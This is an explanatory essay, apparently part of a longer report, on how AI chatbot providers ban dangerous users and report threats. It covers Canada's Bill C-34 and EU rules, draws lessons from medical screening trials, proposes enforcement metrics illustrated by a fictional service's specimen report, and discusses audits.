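Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026 to regulate AI chatbots as well as social media. After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian authorities had promised to make technology companies report threats. The bill would not directly require such reports, but it would make companies disclose their policies and statistics, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

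The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot operator to give a new regulator a plan describing the criteria "if any" that it uses to decide when to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. The plan would also have to state the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances of each, although the public version would leave out the circumstances. Canadians would learn more than OpenAI has disclosed, but the listed items do not include how many cases the operator considered referring but did not, or how many referrals turned out to be false alarms.

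The bill would create a different duty when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This could help users who are distressed and still undecided, but it would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could ignore the advice and would learn which words to avoid.

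Neilson's warning about penalties is reasonable. The regulator could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines for the most serious offences could reach C$20 million or 5%. However, the bill does not penalise a company for missing a particular attacker, and a company with no referral policy could apparently comply by reporting that it had none. The government could still impose a stricter duty later by adding measures for such emergencies through regulation. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Canadian law professor Michael Geist criticises the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations.

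The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Canada to go further and change its Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

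#### The European duty

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime does not have to be imminent, so this threshold appears lower than OpenAI's. But, like the Act's rules on explaining bans, this duty may not apply to private chats, and the Act does not require services to monitor everything their users write.

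#### A narrower duty

A law could require providers to report a user only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and believes the user poses a serious threat. This could avoid much of the over-reporting that Takáts described. The law could also protect providers that report in good faith. It could penalise them for ignoring their own reviewers or having no proper procedure, but not for failing to foresee an attack. Under such a law, OpenAI's investigators would have had to report the Tumbler Ridge user only if they believed she was a credible threat, as the lawsuits allege they did.

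The law should also specify who receives the report. Threat assessment teams, which combine police and mental-health expertise, can check a person's history before deciding whether to send an officer, offer help or do nothing. A local patrol officer who receives a page of alarming quotations has fewer options. Providers that operate worldwide need an exception for countries where the police might use a report to persecute a dissident.

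Some cases below the threshold for a police referral may call for a warning to someone else. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). A parent may know whether the teenager is writing a story or has access to a gun. A mistaken alert does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so a provider can alert a parent on weaker evidence, unless the parent may be the intended victim or a danger to the child.

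## Judging whether enforcement reduces harm

A rise in bans for dangerous use may reflect better detection or more attackers. Even if detection has improved, the extra bans may have prevented little harm, because some of those users would never have hurt anyone and others may have carried on elsewhere. Medical screening has had the same problem for decades, since a programme can find more disease without saving more lives.

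### What screening trials measure

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten criteria, written by James Wilson and Gunner Jungner, for deciding whether to screen people for a disease. Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age* that the two men wanted to get people with undetected disease into treatment without harming people who needed none. The criteria, which HealthKnowledge reproduces, require a suitable test, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and an adequate understanding of how the disease develops.

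AI providers are furthest from meeting the criterion of understanding how the problem develops, because nobody knows what share of people who ask a chatbot about an attack would attempt one. Critics have called the criteria too vague to apply consistently. Andermann and colleagues found that later lists of criteria put more weight on evidence, quality control and accountability.

Prostate cancer shows why it matters how a disease develops. Some prostate tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis. Unlike a false positive, the diagnosis is correct, but the man gains nothing from it and may be harmed by treatment.

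A European trial measured both the benefit and the overdiagnosis from screening men with PSA tests, which measure a protein in the blood. Researchers randomly chose which of 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 to invite for repeated tests. According to The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, 28% of the screened men had at least one positive test, but only 24% of the resulting biopsies found cancer.

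In *European study of prostate cancer screening* (2025), Roobol, de Vos and colleagues reported that after a median of 23 years, deaths from prostate cancer were 13% lower in the group invited to screening. One death was averted for every 456 men invited and every 12 extra cancers diagnosed, compared with one for every 628 men and 18 cancers at 16 years. The harms of screening came early and much of the benefit came late, so a short trial would have made screening look worse than it was.

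In *Screening reduces prostate cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years* (Scheerders, 2025), Roobol says that screening led to about 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men, and that at least half of these cancers would probably never have caused symptoms. A hospital that measured success by diagnoses would have counted all 27 as successes, although screening prevented only about two deaths per 1,000 men.

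A correct ban that prevents no harm is enforcement's equivalent of overdiagnosis. At the fictional service, strict reviewers ban 55 accounts a month for dangerous use, and 50 of those bans are correct. The example assumed that 1 in 100 dangerous users would carry out an attack and that a ban would stop 1 in 10 of those attacks. The service would then prevent one attack for every 1,000 dangerous users it banned, or about one every 20 months. That could easily justify the programme, but the service could not tell from the number of bans alone how many attacks it had prevented.

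Even a very good trial does not settle whether screening is worthwhile. In Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, a doctor writes that the results of one such trial reinforced his opposition to having the test. People must still decide how many unnecessary treatments to accept to prevent one death, much as a provider must decide how many wrong bans to accept to stop one attacker.

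#### False alarms over ten years

Repeated screening also makes a false alarm more likely than a single test does. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) studied almost 3 million mammograms from about 900,000 American women in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*. With standard digital mammography, about 8% of annual scans led doctors to call back a woman who did not have cancer. Over ten years, 56% of women scanned annually would have at least one such false alarm, compared with 38% of women scanned every two years.

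The risk of a false positive in breast cancer screening depends heavily on how doctors run the programme. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* gives a European estimate of only 20% for the chance of at least one false positive over ten scans, two years apart.

The fictional service's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless accounts as dangerous each month. If these errors fell at random, it would wrongly flag about 1.2 million different people over a year. If they fell on the same people every month, it would flag about 100,000 people 12 times each. A provider should therefore report how many different people it has wrongly flagged over a year as well as its monthly rate.

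### Why AI providers can rarely run such a trial

The prostate trial could measure the benefit of screening because it had a comparison group. Better treatment might have reduced deaths over those 23 years anyway, but it would have helped both groups.

To copy this design, an AI provider would have to leave a random selection of suspected attackers alone and count the attacks. Few people would consider that ethical, and the trial would be far too small. Suppose 1% of dangerous users would carry out an attack if left alone, and bans would reduce this to 0.9%. The fictional service would need about 300,000 dangerous users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 new ones a month, the trial would take almost 250 years.

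The provider would also have trouble following up its comparison group, because other companies might ban the same people. A US trial of prostate cancer screening had a similar problem. Up to 90% of the men in its control group had at least one PSA test during the study, according to *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer*. The trial therefore compared two groups of mostly screened men.

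Randomised trials are much more practical for minor violations. The fictional service could randomly choose 10,000 suspected spammers to warn and another 10,000 to ban, then compare how much spam each group sent over the next three months, including from any new accounts it could link to them.

A provider can also introduce a measure in one country first and use other countries for comparison. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an example involving DDoS attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic. From December 2017 to June 2018, UK police bought search adverts warning people in the UK who looked for DDoS attacks that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. This difference makes it more likely that the adverts worked, though something else could have changed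 in the UK at the same time.

### Measures that do not need a trial

A provider can still measure whether it finds dangerous users, how quickly it acts and how often it is wrong. These measures are less informative than a count of prevented attacks would be, and a provider can distort each of them, sometimes unintentionally.

**Recall on planted accounts.** Testers behave like attackers and count how many of their accounts the provider catches, as in the test OpenAI ran before releasing ChatGPT Agent. The accounts should go through the whole process, starting with sign-up. With strict reviewers, the fictional service's overall recall is about 50%. If testers planted 200 accounts and the service caught 100, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be 43% to 57%.

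The provider can raise this figure by using test accounts that are easy to detect or by tuning its detector to the testers' habits. Outsiders should therefore design the test accounts and keep changing their methods.

Police, journalists and other companies sometimes identify dangerous users whom the provider missed. The equivalent in cancer screening is a tumour that doctors find outside the screening programme. *Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials* reports that 3,487 of the 8,444 cancers (41%) in the invited group of the European trial were found this way, some of them in men who had never accepted the invitation to be screened.

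Suppose the fictional service finds 300 dangerous users in six months and learns of 20 more from outside. Outside reports then make up 6% of the known cases. The share may be this low because the service catches most dangerous users itself, or only because outsiders rarely notice them. The provider could also lower the share by counting minor offenders as serious cases or by making tips harder to send. Better cooperation with the police may raise the share even though enforcement has improved.

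The provider can estimate its recall, the share of dangerous users it catches, by checking how many of the dangerous users reported by outsiders were ones it had already banned. If outsiders reported 40 and the provider had already banned 20 of them, its recall would be about 50%. This estimate assumes that outsiders and the provider find users independently. If outsiders mostly notice skilled attackers who succeeded, true recall is probably higher.

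A provider can make the **time from first dangerous activity to action** look shorter by starting the clock at the first flag instead of the first dangerous message. The measure also leaves out everyone the provider never caught, so it can rise when detection improves. Suppose a service catches five attackers after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, a median of six days. If it then also catches two patient attackers after 100 days each, the median rises to eight.

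The averaging method also affects reported times. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* states that some of its median times are medians of the medians for smaller categories, not weighted by the number of reports. If one category had 10,000 reports with a median of one hour, and two others had ten reports each with medians of 100 and 200 hours, the published figure would be 100 hours.

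The return rate of banned users includes only the returns a provider recognises, so a provider that is poor at linking accounts will measure a low rate. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI would have counted the attacker as not having returned, because it had not recognised the return. If half of banned users return and the provider recognises 20% of those who do, it measures a return rate of 10%. If it starts recognising 80%, the measured rate rises to 40% even though users behave as before. Testers can return after a ban and record how often the provider recognises them, and the provider can use that figure to correct its measured rate.

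**The share of review hours by severity** shows how much attention a provider gives to serious harm, but it measures effort, not results. The fictional service spends 54% of its review hours on suspected dangerous accounts and 46% on suspected scams. A manager could raise the first share by relabelling scams as dangerous, or by having reviewers spend longer on hopeless flags for dangerous use. A share close to 100% would also be a bad sign, because reviewers would be spending almost no time on probable scams.

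A single precision figure for all violation types is nearly useless. At the fictional service, 90% of the 999,000 monthly bans for low-harm violations are correct. If all 55 bans for dangerous use were wrong, the combined figure would still round to 90%. A provider can also raise precision by banning only the most obvious offenders, so it should always publish recall as well.

### Where banned users go

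A ban may only move the harm elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. A banned user can sign up with another provider or download a model and run it on their own computer, where no company can monitor them or close their account.

The best evidence for a comparable market comes from booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. Vu and colleagues found that over half of the seized sites returned, after a median of one day. Their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, and DDoS attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, but for only about six weeks at most. A 30% cut for six weeks would reduce a year's attacks by only about 3.5%. Police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, but every site returned and the seizures had minimal effect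 on attacks.

Some operators prepare for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) describes a booter whose replacement address was among the million most popular on the web three days after an earlier seizure. Someone had registered that address six months before and left it unused.

Police in these cases removed the seller, while an AI provider's ban removes one customer and leaves other providers operating. A banned AI user could therefore switch more easily, unless the remaining models are much less useful.

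Research on social media is more encouraging. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit restricted one and banned the other. About 80,000 people posted in the larger community, r/The_Donald, in the 120 days before it moved, and about 38,500 posted on its new site in the 120 days after. For r/Incels, the number fell from about 18,000 to about 2,300. However, members of r/The_Donald became more hostile after the move.

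Other bans had mixed results. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that after Reddit closed about 2,000 communities in 2020, 15.6% of the affected users left, including some of the most abusive, who may have continued elsewhere. When Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, went offline, its members moved to Telegram but returned soon after the forum came back, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that the drop in attention lasted, but it also cites studies in which people banned from Twitter became more active and abusive on Gab, a rival with looser rules.

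These findings are a poor guide to serious AI misuse, because banning an influencer takes away their audience, which someone writing ransomware doesn't need. AI companies appear to have published no measurement of how many banned users move to another model, so a provider has to estimate the number. If 80% of banned attackers move to a model that is 60% as useful to them, and harm is proportional to usefulness, the ban prevents 52% of the harm. A provider that had assumed no one would move would need to roughly double its threshold for a ban.

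### A specimen report

The fictional service could publish the following for January to June. This example assumes 100 new dangerous users a month, and several of the other figures are invented.

| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bans for low-harm violations | 5,994,000, of which 90% were correct (1,000 rechecked) |
| Bans for scams | 2,200, of which 95% were correct (500 rechecked) |
| Bans for dangerous use | 350, of which 91% were correct (all rechecked) |
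| Harmless users flagged as dangerous at least once | 400,000 |
| Planted dangerous accounts caught | 100 of 200 |
| Dangerous users first learned of from outside | 20 of 320 |
| Dangerous users reported from outside whom the service had already banned | 20 of 40 |
| Time from first dangerous activity to action | Median 19 days, and over 45 days for a quarter of cases |
| Banned dangerous users known to have returned | 64 of 320 |
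| Planted returning users recognised | 20 of 50 |
| Review hours | 54% on suspected dangerous use, 46% on suspected scams |

An outsider could estimate from these figures that there were probably about 600 dangerous users in total, because the service found 300 itself and both estimates put its recall at about 50%. They could also estimate that the true rate of return after a ban was probably nearer 50% than the measured 20%, because the service recognised returning testers only 40% of the time. The obvious weakness is that the service missed about half of the dangerous users.

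The report would also help explain changes in the number of bans. If bans for dangerous use doubled in the next half-year while recall on planted accounts stayed at 50%, the service would probably have faced twice as many dangerous users. If recall had risen sharply, better detection would account for some of the increase. Readers couldn't distinguish these cases if the report gave only a total of about 6 million bans.

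Publishing these figures could help attackers, who would learn that they typically have 19 days. The service could publish the number of days as a broad range and give the details only to auditors. It should also keep its recall for each method of attack private, since attackers would learn from it which methods work.

AI companies publish much less than this. Anthropic reports one total for bans, along with appeals, overturned bans and child-safety reports, which is not enough to fill in any of the rows above. OpenAI's transparency page lists child-safety reports and 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no ban total.

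OpenAI's EU report is more detailed. It breaks down enforcement actions by type of violation, how OpenAI found the violation and what restriction it applied. But it counts warnings as suspensions and may include several actions against one piece of content, so readers can't tell how many people lost their accounts. OpenAI's promised half-yearly safety report could fill some of these gaps if it includes error rates.

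### Outside audits

A provider that writes its own report also chooses its definitions and samples, so someone independent should check them. The European Union has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which requires OpenAI to submit to independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

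These powers may not apply to account enforcement. The designation clearly covers search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it does, approved researchers could request data to judge whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which would reveal almost nothing about bans based on private conversations.

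Auditors can check some figures with little intrusion on users' privacy. Rechecking all 350 of the fictional service's bans for dangerous use, with two half-hour readings each, would take 350 hours, or about two months of one person's work. The auditors should choose the cases themselves and read them on the provider's systems, with a record of each access. Removing names helps protect users, but a conversation about someone's job, illness or family can still identify them.

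Measuring recall with planted accounts is far less intrusive than reading ordinary accounts, because it involves only the testers' own conversations. Auditors who read ordinary accounts might have to open millions of harmless ones to find a few missed attackers. The provider would need to approve the test in advance without learning which accounts belong to the testers.

Deleting data also limits what an auditor can check. If a provider erases conversations after 30 days, an auditor who reviews its decisions once a year cannot re-examine most of them. The provider could keep the evidence for each serious ban until the next audit, but it would then hold sensitive material about wrongly banned users for longer.

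Displacement is the hardest thing to audit because auditing it requires information from several companies. The prostate researchers faced a similar obstacle. Roobol told Scheerders that changes in national privacy laws had made it impractical to combine individual records across Europe, so each country's team would continue separately. AI providers could compare coded versions of banned users' email addresses or payment details without sharing users' conversations. This would catch people who reuse those details but miss careful attackers who use new identities and anyone who had switched to a downloaded model.
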